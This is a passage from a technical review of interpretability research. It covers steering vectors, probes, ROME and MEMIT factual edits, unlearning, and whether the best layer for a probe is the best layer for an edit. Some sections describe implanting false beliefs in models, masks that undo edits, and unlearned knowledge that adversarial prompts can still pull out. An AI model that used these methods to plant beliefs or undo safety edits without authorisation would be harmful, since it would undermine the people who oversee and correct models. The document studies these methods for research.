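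The steering experiment is a solid test of whether adding a probe direction changes a model's answers. Adding the direction to the residual stream of Qwen2-7B while it answered 617 TruthfulQA questions changed its error rate from 0.61 at the most negative strength to 0.52 at the most positive, a difference of 9.1 percentage points. Random and orthogonal directions changed the error rate by less than one point. Across six models, the effect ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points.

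Erasing the subspace reduced the AUROC for detecting correct answers to chance level (0.48 to 0.51) in five models. Cho and colleagues take this to mean that the subspace is necessary, but the AUROC measures how well a classifier detects correctness, not how well the model answers. The drop shows that the information is no longer linearly readable. To test whether the model depends on the subspace, we'd need to erase it while the model answers questions and see whether the error rate changes.

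Cho and colleagues note that their estimate of dimension comes from DAS alone. They trained DAS to flip the model's prediction by swapping from 1 to 32 dimensions between correct and incorrect examples. The best results came at 1 dimension in GPT-2 Large, 3 in Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, and 5 in GPT-2. In four of the five models, performance was clearly worse at 32 dimensions than at the best number.

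Makelov and colleagues' criticism applies only partly, because they expect fewer illusions in the residual stream, where these swaps were made, than in an MLP. Tanyel and Ayvaz's results are more of a problem, since all their sites were in the residual stream too. If training rewards a larger effect, DAS may find one or two directions that change the output as much as many directions do in an ordinary run. Their theory also predicts that extra dimensions won't raise the largest possible effect when the output responds to one shared direction. We would then expect a peak at a low number of dimensions however many dimensions the model normally uses.

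The drop at 32 dimensions is inconclusive because AUROC fell only 0.01 to 0.03 from its peak, and a larger subspace has more parameters to overfit. The safest reading of the DAS result is therefore that five dimensions are enough to control the prediction at the layers tested. Comparing each swap with whole-state patching would show whether those five dimensions reproduce the network's own effect or exceed it.

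## Do weight edits act through concept directions?

An activation edit usually starts with a direction that someone has chosen, so we know in advance what to compare it with. Most weight edits start with a behaviour, such as a fact that the model should state differently, and an algorithm works out how to change the weights. The changed weights still move the hidden state in some direction, but we have to find that direction before we can ask whether it is related to a concept.

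### How ROME rewrites a fact

ROME (rank-one model editing) changes one fact at a time. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. In one example, they edit a model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. ROME edits the second weight matrix, W, of a single MLP layer. The layer multiplies W by a vector of neuron activations, k, and adds the result to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory in which the key k identifies the subject and the value Wk holds what the model recalls about it.

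ROME first finds the subject's key, k*. It runs the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random texts, records the neuron activations at the last token of the name, and averages them.

The second step is to find a new value, v*. ROME searches for a vector that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. The search minimises

average of −log P(new answer) + KL divergence on "Space Needle is a"

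The second term keeps the model's general description of the subject close to what it was. Neither term uses a probe or examples labelled with a concept. The value is a vector that produces the right output, so ROME is more like DAS than like a method that starts from a probe.

The third step changes W so that the key k* retrieves v*, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible in the least-squares sense. The solution is W + ΔW, with

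ΔW = (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Here C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia. ΔW is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one.

After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the requested answer 99.8% of the time on 10,000 question-and-answer facts.

MEMIT, by the same group, extends ROME to many facts. It computes one update for a batch of keys and values and spreads it over several layers. For a single fact, MEMIT differs from ROME only in spreading the update.

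### A rank-one edit is a steering vector with a variable strength

We can see how the edit moves the hidden state by multiplying ΔW by an arbitrary input x:

ΔW x = s(x) (v* − Wk*), with s(x) = k*ᵀC⁻¹x / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*

The edit always adds a multiple of the same vector, v* − Wk*, and only the strength s(x) depends on the text. The strength is 1 when x is the subject's own key and ideally close to 0 otherwise.

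The strength comes from the vector C⁻¹k*, which has the same form as a least-squares probe for the subject. Suppose the keys have two units, C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) as in the two-unit example, and the subject's key is (1, 0). Then C⁻¹k* = (1, −1), so s(x) = x1 − x2. A different subject with the key (1, 1) gets a strength of 0, so the edit has no effect on it. If ROME used k* instead of C⁻¹k*, the strength would be x1, and that subject would receive the full edit.

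So ROME in effect uses a probe, but only to recognise the subject. The vector it writes, v* − Wk*, comes entirely from searching for a value that produces the desired output. As with any steering vector, the edit can work even if this vector isn't the model's own direction for "in Paris".

### Splitting the vector that a factual edit writes

*SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) gives the most direct measurement of where a factual edit's effect lies. It starts with the vector δ that MEMIT-style methods add to the residual stream at the subject's last token. These methods use gradient descent to find a δ that makes the new answer more likely, with a penalty to limit side effects.

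For each fact, they also fitted two directions of length 1. One, w₁, is meant to promote the new answer, and the other, w₂, to support the old one. The edit that defines them swaps the state's values along the two directions, and it simplifies to

h* = h + (h·w₂ − h·w₁)(w₁ − w₂)

If w₁ and w₂ are at right angles, and the state has a value of 1 along w₁ and 5 along w₂, the edit swaps the values by adding 4 to the first and subtracting 4 from the second. Training adjusts w₁ and w₂ to make the new answer as likely as possible after the swap, and penalizes overlap between them. So these directions also come from the output rather than from a probe.

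Park, Kim and Jo then split the ordinary vector δ into its projection onto the plane of w₁ and w₂ and an orthogonal remainder. They steered Llama 3 8B with each part alone and averaged the results over 1,000 edits from CounterFact, a standard set of facts with false replacement answers.

| Part of δ | Share of squared length | Probability of the new answer | Logit of the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
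| In the plane of w₁ and w₂ | 24.17% | 0.67 | −1.44 |
| Orthogonal remainder | 75.83% | 0.59 | −1.72 |

The plane covers two of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector would have about 0.05% of its squared length there. δ has 24%, about 500 times as much, so the two searches found partly the same directions. The part of δ in the plane had a larger effect than the remainder, even though it was shorter (49% of δ's length against 87%). Park, Kim and Jo take this as support for confining edits to the plane.

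But the remainder did almost as well. Even without the two directions that a search had picked for their effect, the vector usually produced the new answer. The unedited model got all of these facts right, so the new answer must have started with a probability below 0.5, and probably far below. The two probabilities suggest that either part of the vector is often enough by itself. They add up to more than 1, so we can't read them as shares of the effect.

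This is evidence against the idea that a factual edit works through one or two special directions. The experiment doesn't measure how much of the effect lies along a probe direction. I expect less than in this plane, since nothing in the search for δ favours a probe direction.

Confining the edit did reduce the damage to other facts. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100, *SUIT*'s method produced the new answer 99.7% of the time and preserved 74.2% of answers about similar subjects. MEMIT preserved 28.2%, and AlphaEdit, which is based on MEMIT but designed to protect existing knowledge, preserved 31.0%.

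Some of this improvement came from restricting the key. Many subjects' keys share components, and *SUIT*'s method removes these before computing the update. On prompts about similar subjects, the shared components accounted for 68% of the squared size of MEMIT's change at the first edited layer and 81% of AlphaEdit's, but only 2% of *SUIT*'s. Restricting either the key or the written vector alone also beat AlphaEdit's overall score, so the unrestricted vector probably contains some movement that the edit doesn't need.

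### Does the edit have to go where the model keeps the fact?

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit by causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's name to lower the probability of the right answer, then restored one hidden state to its original value and measured how much of that probability returned. In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. At that token, the contribution from MLP layers peaked at 6.6 points and from attention at 1.6, so they edited a middle MLP layer.

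*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, by Hase and colleagues, provided early evidence against the idea that tracing shows where to edit. They traced 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and edited each fact at several layers. If the idea were right, edits should work better at layers where the tracing effect for that fact is larger. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero.

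They also used regression to predict how much each edit raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance. Adding the tracing effect brought this to 94.8%.

Those two percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Tests with other methods and goals, including fine-tuning, erasing a fact and strengthening one, support the result better. Across these tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most when the edit had to restore the right answer from the same noisy input that tracing uses, a task that closely matches the tracing experiment but has little practical use.

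Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. This fits the structure of the residual stream, where every layer adds to the same sum. A vector from an early or a later layer can push the final state towards "Paris", even if neither layer contributed much to "Seattle".

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about unlearning, which means making a model forget selected material while it keeps the rest. They worked with value vectors, the directions that an MLP's neurons write to the residual stream. The MLP's output is a weighted sum m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where each v is one neuron's value vector and each m is that neuron's activation.

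In a first test, they used three existing methods to rank value vectors by their relevance to a set of fictitious authors, then trained only the top 10% to make the model forget those authors. Training a random 10% instead balanced forgetting and retention better than any of the three methods. In Llama 3.1 8B, the random choice scored 0.529 (higher is better), against 0.491 to 0.525 for the three methods. In OLMo 2 7B, it scored 0.582, against 0.508 to 0.542.

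The three methods might have chosen the wrong vectors. To rule that out, Lee and colleagues decided in advance where the knowledge would go. They first trained a model on everything except the material to be forgotten, then taught it that material while updating only a random 10% of its value vectors. Finally, they ran unlearning either in those vectors or in a different random 10%.

Editing the right place rather than the wrong one made no clear difference across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, with every p-value above 0.3. With the method that gave the best balance, Llama scored 0.619 in the right place and 0.625 in the wrong one, while OLMo scored 0.639 and 0.638. The experiment used only five random seeds, so it could have missed a small advantage, but these differences are tiny.

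A sum of two value vectors shows how this can happen. Let v₁ = (3, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), with activations 2 and 1, so the output is (6, 1). We can get (0, 1) either by setting v₁ to zero or by changing v₂ to (−6, 1), which cancels v₁'s contribution. The second change would do harm on an input that activates only v₂. But with thousands of value vectors to adjust, training can apparently find combinations of changes that do little harm on other inputs.

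Lee and colleagues also trained the model to reproduce, layer by layer, the MLP outputs it had before it learned the material. Editing value vectors in the wrong place could match those outputs about as well as editing the right ones, so a layer's output can be almost the same even when entirely different weights are edited. Ordinary training doesn't confine knowledge to a random tenth of the value vectors, as this experiment did, and the results may differ when knowledge is spread more widely.

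An edit's location could still affect its robustness. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, distinguish the layers that look up a fact from the later layers that extract it for the answer. They expect edits to the lookup layers to be more robust, because an edit to the extraction step could leave the fact in the hidden state, where an adversary could extract it another way.

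### Replacing an answer or drowning it out

If other layers still contribute the old fact, an edit may only be overpowering it. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Mask to Rule Them All* by trying to undo edits without knowing what they were.

They edited thousands of facts one at a time with ROME, and 1,000 facts at once with MEMIT, then trained one mask for each combination of method and model. Each mask zeroes a fixed set of entries in the edited weight matrix. They trained the masks to restore the original answer, zero few weights, and keep the model's other predictions close to the original model's. In the next table, an edit counts as reversed if the original answer becomes more probable than the new one.

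| Method | Model | Weights removed | Training edits reversed | Unseen edits reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% |

In every case, a single mask reversed at least 80% of the edits it was trained on and about 70% or more of the held-out edits, which covered different subjects but the same ten relations. Before masking, the original answer was ahead in at most 7.2% of cases.

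This is good evidence that the original answers survived the edits. The mask only removes weights and cannot store the answers to unseen questions, so those answers must come from the rest of the model. This also fits Hase and colleagues' "override" explanation.

It's more surprising that one mask works for so many facts. Holmov and colleagues conclude that all the edits depend on the same small part of the weight matrix. ROME's formula may explain why, though this is a guess. The factor C⁻¹ gives large weights to combinations of neurons that vary little in ordinary text, just as a least-squares probe does. Edits for different subjects could therefore concentrate on the same low-variance neurons.

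The edits also produced unusually strong signals in GPT-2 XL, where the edited layer contributed 35 times as much to the new answer as it normally does to an original answer (4.55 against 0.13). The model gave new answers an average probability of 0.87 after ROME edits, compared with 0.045 for the original answers before editing. The edited fact therefore doesn't look like an ordinary fact with a different answer. In Llama 3.2, the signal at the edited layer was only modestly stronger than normal.

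Holmov and colleagues attribute the edits' success to "overattention", in which later attention layers respond too strongly to the edited signal and suppress the old fact. Attention contributed much more to the new answer after an edit, and the mask removed the excess. But attention normally copies information from the subject to the end of the prompt, so a stronger vector at the subject would raise attention's contribution even if attention patterns did not change. Repeating the edits with attention patterns frozen, as Tanyel and Ayvaz did for DAS, would distinguish between the two explanations.

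In a final test, they kept the mask in place while making new edits with ROME, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that the masked weights are necessary for editing. The weights clearly help, but more than a third of edits still succeeded without them.

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, also found that attention in the middle and later layers contributes most to promoting the new answer. But they found that MLP layers helped to suppress the old answer, while Holmov and colleagues found that later MLPs changed little. The studies made different comparisons, so these findings may be compatible. Both studies divide the output into contributions from each layer, which describes an edited run but doesn't show what would happen if a contribution were missing.

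### When the old answer comes back

If an edit only suppresses the old answer, that answer might return under the right conditions. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* by putting a short text about the old answer before the question. The text was an encyclopedia summary of the old answer, a repetition of it, or a question that mentioned it, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" The table shows how often the edited Llama 3 8B then gave the old answer.

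| Editing method | New answer without added text | Old answer after summary | Old answer after repetition | Old answer after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100% | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 73% | 68% | 35% |

These figures don't measure how often old answers return in general use, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases where the effect had already occurred. The added text also names the old answer, so the model might partly be copying it from the prompt.

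They therefore looked for where the old answer takes over. They ran the edited model with and without the added text, then copied hidden states from the run with the text into the run without it. Copying states from earlier layers at the subject's last token made the new answer less likely, but it was still more likely than the old one. Copying states from later layers at the prompt's last token made the old answer more likely than the new one.

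They traced this reversal to particular attention heads in the later layers. An attention head writes to the residual stream through an output matrix, and the left singular vectors of that matrix are the directions in which it can write. Some of these directions contained information about the old answer and contributed to its return. In these cases, identifiable directions do seem to carry the old fact, but they are in parts of the model that the edit did not change.

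Suppressing a fact also fails to change the model's answers to questions that depend on it. Cao and colleagues tested ROME on questions that combine an edited fact with another fact. In GPT-2 XL, the edits succeeded 96% of the time, but accuracy on two kinds of these questions was 22% and 0%.

Unlearning shows a similar pattern. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified "concept vectors", parameter vectors that each encode a concrete concept, for hundreds of concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use while the model was running. Removing the vectors directly removed the knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to adversarial prompts. A weight edit can therefore act on a concept direction if it targets that direction, but training only on outputs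 seems to create little pressure to change it.

### Does an edited fact look true to a probe?

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes to test whether a model represents a fact implanted by an edit in the same way as one it learned normally. This was one of the paper's three criteria for "belief depth". The other two were whether the implanted fact carries over to related questions, such as estimates several steps removed, and whether it survives direct challenges.

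Editing methods that target particular mechanisms in the model failed to implant facts deeply. Fine-tuning on documents written as if the fact were true often succeeded, and the implanted beliefs behaved much like genuine ones. But when the implanted fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world, the belief was fragile and the probes could distinguish it from genuine ones.

The type of weight edit therefore matters. Training on many documents has to produce the right answer in many contexts, so it may be more likely to change whatever the model normally uses to represent a fact. ROME optimises one vector until the model gives the desired answer to one prompt. Even so, a probe that classifies an implanted fact as genuine shows only that the model's internal states for implanted and genuine facts are similar.

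### What fine-tuning changes in the hidden states

Fine-tuning updates all the weights, so it doesn't produce a single vector that we can split. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) instead compared hidden states before and after fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 separately on four tasks. Chopra measured the cosine between old and new states on 100 held-out texts, or 13 for tool calling. Chopra also measured the cosine between old and new feature strengths, using a sparse autoencoder with 262,000 features trained on the original model. In each cell below, the first number is for the raw states and the second is for the feature strengths.

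| Task | Training examples | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 2,000 | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 2,000 | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 50 | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

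The raw states stayed very similar, with cosines of at least 0.960, while the cosine between feature strengths fell as low as 0.557. Chopra concludes that the features changed substantially even though the states looked similar.

A cosine of 0.96 is a larger change than it sounds. If two vectors of the same length have that cosine, their difference is 28% as long as either vector, and many steering edits are no larger than that.

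The two measures can also disagree when a large constant part of the state dominates the cosine. Suppose training changes the state from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1), where the 10 is present in every text. The cosine between these states is 0.99. An autoencoder subtracts a constant vector first, so its features might change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. The features are more informative here, but subtracting the average state would have revealed the same change without an autoencoder.

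The feature comparison may exaggerate the change as well, because Chopra's autoencoders learned their features only from the original model's states. Li also found with TopK autoencoders that a small movement can switch features on or off, so a switched feature doesn't necessarily reflect a real change in the computation.

Chopra also found that a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance in the change at layer 7, depending on the task. At layer 22, the largest share for any direction Chopra singled out was only 17% to 33%. So, at least in the early layer, fine-tuning looks more like steering than one might expect from an update to every weight.

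Chopra added these directions to the original model's states and ran the result through the autoencoder to see which features switched on or off. This doesn't show how the model's behaviour changes. To measure that, we'd need to run the rest of the model with the directions added or removed.

### Weight edits built from a concept direction

Some weight edits start from a concept direction. *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the inputs to three attention heads of a model that analyses particle collisions. It found features for neutral particles below a certain threshold, then made a rank-one change to one weight matrix per head to stop the heads from reading those features. The edits were less effective in larger models because these spread the response over more heads. Editing three heads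 in a medium-sized model left 35% of the response, and editing four in a large model left 58%.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, studied how long such edits last. One experiment aimed to make replies shorter. They took the mean difference between states for prompts that ask for a brief answer and prompts that call for a long one, scaled it to length 1 to get a direction d, and changed each matrix W that writes to the residual stream to

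W + a d(dᵀW)

This edit multiplies the part of the matrix's output along d by 1 + a and leaves the rest unchanged, so by construction it acts entirely through the concept direction. Glass and colleagues chose the strength a separately for each layer, to shorten replies while changing other predictions as little as possible.

They then trained the edited models further, using either supervised fine-tuning on a general set of instructions and answers or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The table shows the average reply length in tokens.

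| Model | Unedited | Edited | After fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |

The edit kept its effect in all five models after RLHF and in the three Llama models after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning returned SOLAR's replies to their original length and reversed most of the change in Qwen. But further training undid at most 0.79% of the weight edit in any of the paper's 20 training runs. In a second experiment, on a safety-related behaviour, the behaviour also partly returned while the edit stayed in place.

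Part of SOLAR's recovery may be unrelated to the edit. Fine-tuning on longer answers could lengthen any model's replies, and the control results for reply length cover only RLHF. Even so, we can't check whether an edit still works by looking for it in the weights.

Glass and colleagues suggest that the models developed other ways of producing the behaviour that bypass the edit. That is possible, but the behaviour could also have returned along d. Suppose a matrix writes the value z₁ along d, where z₁ and z₂ are two of its inputs, and the edit doubles this to 2z₁. Training that then changes this to 2z₁ − z₂ undoes none of the edit by Glass and colleagues' measure, because the new term is at right angles to the edit. But when z₁ and z₂ are both 1, the edit raises the value along d from 1 to 2 and the training returns it to 1.

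Their measurements don't rule this out. Further training changed the weights along d 2.9 times as much as along a random direction, but the pattern of change was nearly at right angles to the original weights. Glass and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the behaviour still depends on d. Recording the hidden state's value along d before the edit, after the edit and after further training would show whether it had returned to normal in SOLAR. If it had, the next step would be to change the value again and see whether the replies became shorter.

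## How often does a good probe lead to a good edit?

A probe can suggest which direction to use for an edit, and comparing probes across layers can suggest where to make it. Several studies from 2026 tested one or both of these uses. We can't get a general success rate from them, because nobody chose the concepts at random and the tests were very different. Some edits only had to make one word more likely than another, while others had to turn wrong answers into right ones.

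### Output format and invented entities

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, compared an easy case with a hard one in Gemma 2 2B. The easy case was output format. When asked for an answer in the JSON data format, the model always wrapped it in code fences, the marks that set off code in formatted text. A clean answer starts with a brace and a wrapped one with a fence, so they computed a direction by subtracting the model's output vector for the fence from the one for the brace. The state's value along this direction showed which form the model was about to use. Adding the direction at layers 20 to 25, near the end of the network, removed the fences from every answer, which none of 100 random directions did.

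This direction works for both probing and editing almost by construction. The model scores tokens with their output vectors, so near the end of the network the state's value along this direction is roughly the gap between the two tokens' scores. That value predicts which token the model will choose, and raising it changes the choice. We should expect the same of any behaviour that depends on a single token. But a direction built in the usual way, from the states of fenced and clean answers, was nearly at right angles to this one, so the agreement doesn't extend to directions found that way.

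The hard case was questions about things that don't exist, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" The model made up an answer about 70% of the time. From layer 5 on, a linear probe separated invented entities from real ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000.

Galeone and colleagues tried two detection directions as edits. The mean difference made the model refuse less often, the opposite of the aim. The other direction was a partial success, despite the paper's title. It came from subtracting the output vectors of confident opening words, such as "The", from those of cautious ones, such as "Unfortunately". Editing with it cut made-up answers from about 70% to about 40% and caused no refusals on 50 questions about real entities.

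The paper's central measurement is the cosine between this cautious-word direction and a refusal direction, built from the output vectors of words such as "cannot" minus those of words such as "Yes". The cosine was 0.12 in Gemma 2 2B and at most 0.20 in three other models. Galeone and colleagues take these consistently low values as a sign that the models use largely separate directions to detect invented entities and to refuse.

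But the word lists alone could produce a value like this. Both directions add the vector for "I" and subtract the one for "The", while the first adds "It" and the second subtracts it. The first direction averages five words on each side and the second averages four. If all the output vectors had the same length and were at right angles, the cosine would be

(1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / (√(2/5) × √(1/2)) = 0.11

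Real output vectors aren't arranged so neatly, but a cosine of 0.12 may reflect the shared words more than anything the models learned.

Galeone and colleagues also concluded that the cosine doesn't predict which behaviours an edit can change. For output format, the cosine between the steering direction and a detection direction built from states was also near zero, although format is easy to steer. Many directions can detect invented entities, and the two that they tried as edits had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other, so there is no single detection direction to compare with the steering direction. Llama 3.2 1B, with a cosine of 0.20, refused every question about an invented entity, while Gemma usually made something up.

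The two behaviours did differ in how well the steering direction detected them. Its AUROC was about 1 for format and about 0.7 for invented entities. With only two behaviours, it's too early to call this a rule.

Lastly, they rotated the cautious-word direction by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. On questions with plausible invented facts, such as a made-up treaty, refusals rose from 13% without an edit to 60%, with one false refusal among 55 real questions. It isn't clear how much the rotation contributed, because this test didn't include the unrotated direction. In a smaller, earlier test on 20 invented entities, the unrotated direction gave a refusal rate of 85%, and every angle from 0 to 90 degrees gave between 80% and 90%.

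### Probes that detect mistakes

Making a model refuse is easier than making it give the right answer. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to correct wrong answers in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained probes to tell right from wrong answers to 500 trivia questions. The best AUROC for each model ranged from 0.58 to 0.73, and in the five largest models, the model's own confidence predicted correctness better than the probe did. They then edited one layer just before the answer began, adding the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers at six strengths. The edit corrected no wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

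Roy and colleagues give two possible reasons why the edit failed, and say they can't tell which is right. The direction may accompany mistakes without causing them, or the edit may have been badly set up. The noise-cancelling weights of a trained probe can't explain the failure, because the edit used class averages instead.

A third possibility is that the models never learned the answers. GPT-2 Small got only 13% of the questions right, and a direction for correctness can't supply a missing fact. An edit that changed many answers should also have fixed a few by luck, so the exact zero probably means that most of these edits changed few answers.

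Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied mistakes that Llama 3.1 8B could often avoid. The model answered each medical exam question ten times, and Liu labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if at least six of the ten answers were right. Taking the majority answer raised accuracy on the test set by 7.4 percentage points. A probe at the best layer told overthinking mistakes from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy.

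Liu tried 29 versions of steering with fixed vectors on 1,273 test questions, and none reliably raised accuracy. Steering with a vector for each kind of mistake changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with a confidence interval from −2.8 to +2.4. This rules out a large gain but not a small one. Liu argues that 29 results near zero make even a gain of 2.5 points practically impossible, but he seems to treat the results as independent, although they come from the same questions and closely related vectors.

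To explain the failure, Liu measured how much the vectors for three kinds of mistake overlap: overthinking, missing knowledge and faulty reasoning. Each vector was the model's average state after correct answers minus its average state after one kind of mistake. On average, 88% of a vector lay along a shared direction that separates correct from incorrect answers in general. Steering along this direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Liu suggests that the signal for a mistake is mixed with computation that the model needs to answer any question.

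The 88% doesn't explain by itself why the edit failed. The edit was meant to make answers correct, so a vector that points mostly towards correctness seems ideal. Surprisingly, a probe can use this direction to detect whether an answer is correct, but editing along it doesn't make answers correct.

One reason may be that Liu took the states from the end of each response, after any mistake had happened. A probe there could tell overthinking from other mistakes with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 54.4% for a probe at the end of the question. The vectors may therefore partly describe symptoms of a mistake. They can't describe only symptoms, though, because projecting out the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while projecting out random directions made almost no difference.

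Liu also points to refusal, which steering can change. The refusal direction has only about 0.1% in common with the shared direction, but refusal has little to do with medical mistakes, and almost any unrelated direction, even a random one, would overlap about as little. Liu rightly presents this as a comparison of two cases, not as a tested way to predict steerability.

### Is the best layer for a probe the best layer for an edit?

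Researchers often steer at the layer where a probe is most accurate. The erasure experiments on part of speech in BERT gave one reason to doubt this rule, because erasure did the most damage at a later layer than those where probes did best. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested the rule in three models that accept text, sound and images. They added mean differences for emotions, after removing the two directions along which the states varied most. A separate classifier then scored the emotion in the generated text from 0 to 1.

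In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the probe was most accurate at layer 27. Steering towards joy at that layer raised the joy score by 0.02, the same as steering in a random direction. Steering towards joy at layer 18 raised it by 0.15, and spreading the edit over layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 raised it by 0.55.

The ratio of 26 compares an edit at four layers with an edit at one. When both edits use a single layer, the ratio is about 7. Wang and colleagues conclude that the position of the edit matters more than the number of layers, and the ratios support this. In absolute terms, however, moving the edit from layer 27 to layer 18 added 0.13, and using four layers instead of one added another 0.40. Both ratios are also unreliable because they divide by the effect at layer 27, which is close to zero. Subtracting the effects of the random directions first raises the ratio of 26 to more than 300.

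Layer 27 seems to be a poor place to steer this model. In a sweep of all 28 layers, steering had almost no effect in the first six or the last three, and the largest effects were at layers 17 to 20. The weak effect at layer 27 isn't very surprising, since no later layer can act on the edit.

Probe accuracy was a better guide to the steering effect than the paper's title suggests. Across layers, the correlation between the two was 0.45 in Qwen, 0.55 in Phi-4-Multimodal and 0.36 in MiniCPM-o. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to call the two dissociated if their correlation was below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart. All three models met only the second criterion, with gaps of 7, 10 and 9 layers.

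In Qwen, the probe reached 95% of its best accuracy at layer 20, which was also the best layer for steering when the emotions were combined. Choosing the first layer to reach that threshold would have worked well, but the layer where the probe was most accurate was one of the worst for steering.

Wang and colleagues recommend steering between the middle and about three quarters of the way through a model, because the best layer for steering was 48% to 74% of the way through each of the three models they tested. Three models are limited evidence for that advice, and the evidence from one of them, MiniCPM-o, is weak. Steering four of its layers at once raised the joy score by only 0.02, with a confidence interval that included zero, so its best layer may have scored highest by chance.

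They suggest that an edit has to arrive before the model settles on a word. To find that point in Qwen, they applied the model's final word-scoring step to the states at earlier layers. The word for the target emotion typically entered the top 50 candidates at layer 23, shortly after the best layers for steering. They turned this idea into a formula:

steering effect at layer L ∝ max(0, probe accuracy − θ) × max(0, layers remaining − τ)

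With θ and τ fitted separately to each model, the formula predicted the best layer correctly in Qwen but was off by one layer in Phi-4 and by nine in MiniCPM-o. This is a weak test because two parameters are fitted to predict a single layer, and the formula still failed it in MiniCPM-o.

Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, found that how useful probes are for choosing a layer to edit depends on the setting. They studied speech recognition models, which make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. Their edits pushed the states of the group with more errors towards those of a group with fewer. When they steered Whisper using mean differences for gender, the rank correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and its steering benefit was 0.004. Probe accuracy peaked at layer 9 and steering benefit at layer 23. When they steered HuBERT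 using mean differences for age, the correlation was 0.64, with probe accuracy peaking at layer 13 and steering benefit at layer 12.

The benefits were all small, so noise may have lowered some of these correlations. Bourrel and colleagues reported results for all 22 settings they reran, most of which had looked promising in earlier sweeps. In nine, the confidence interval showed fewer errors, but none reduced the share of wrong words by as much as 0.7 percentage points. The largest reduction, for Spanish speakers of English, was from 12.0% to 11.3% on 36 recordings. The gap between Spanish and English speakers was 8.7 points.

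### Where edits worked

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, provide the best evidence that a good probe can lead to a good edit. They studied facts such as "Tokyo is part of Japan" in five domains. To make the model place Tokyo in France, they edited its state for "Tokyo". At every layer, they subtracted a direction for "part of Japan" and added one for "part of France". They counted the edit as a success if the model then gave France a higher probability than Japan.

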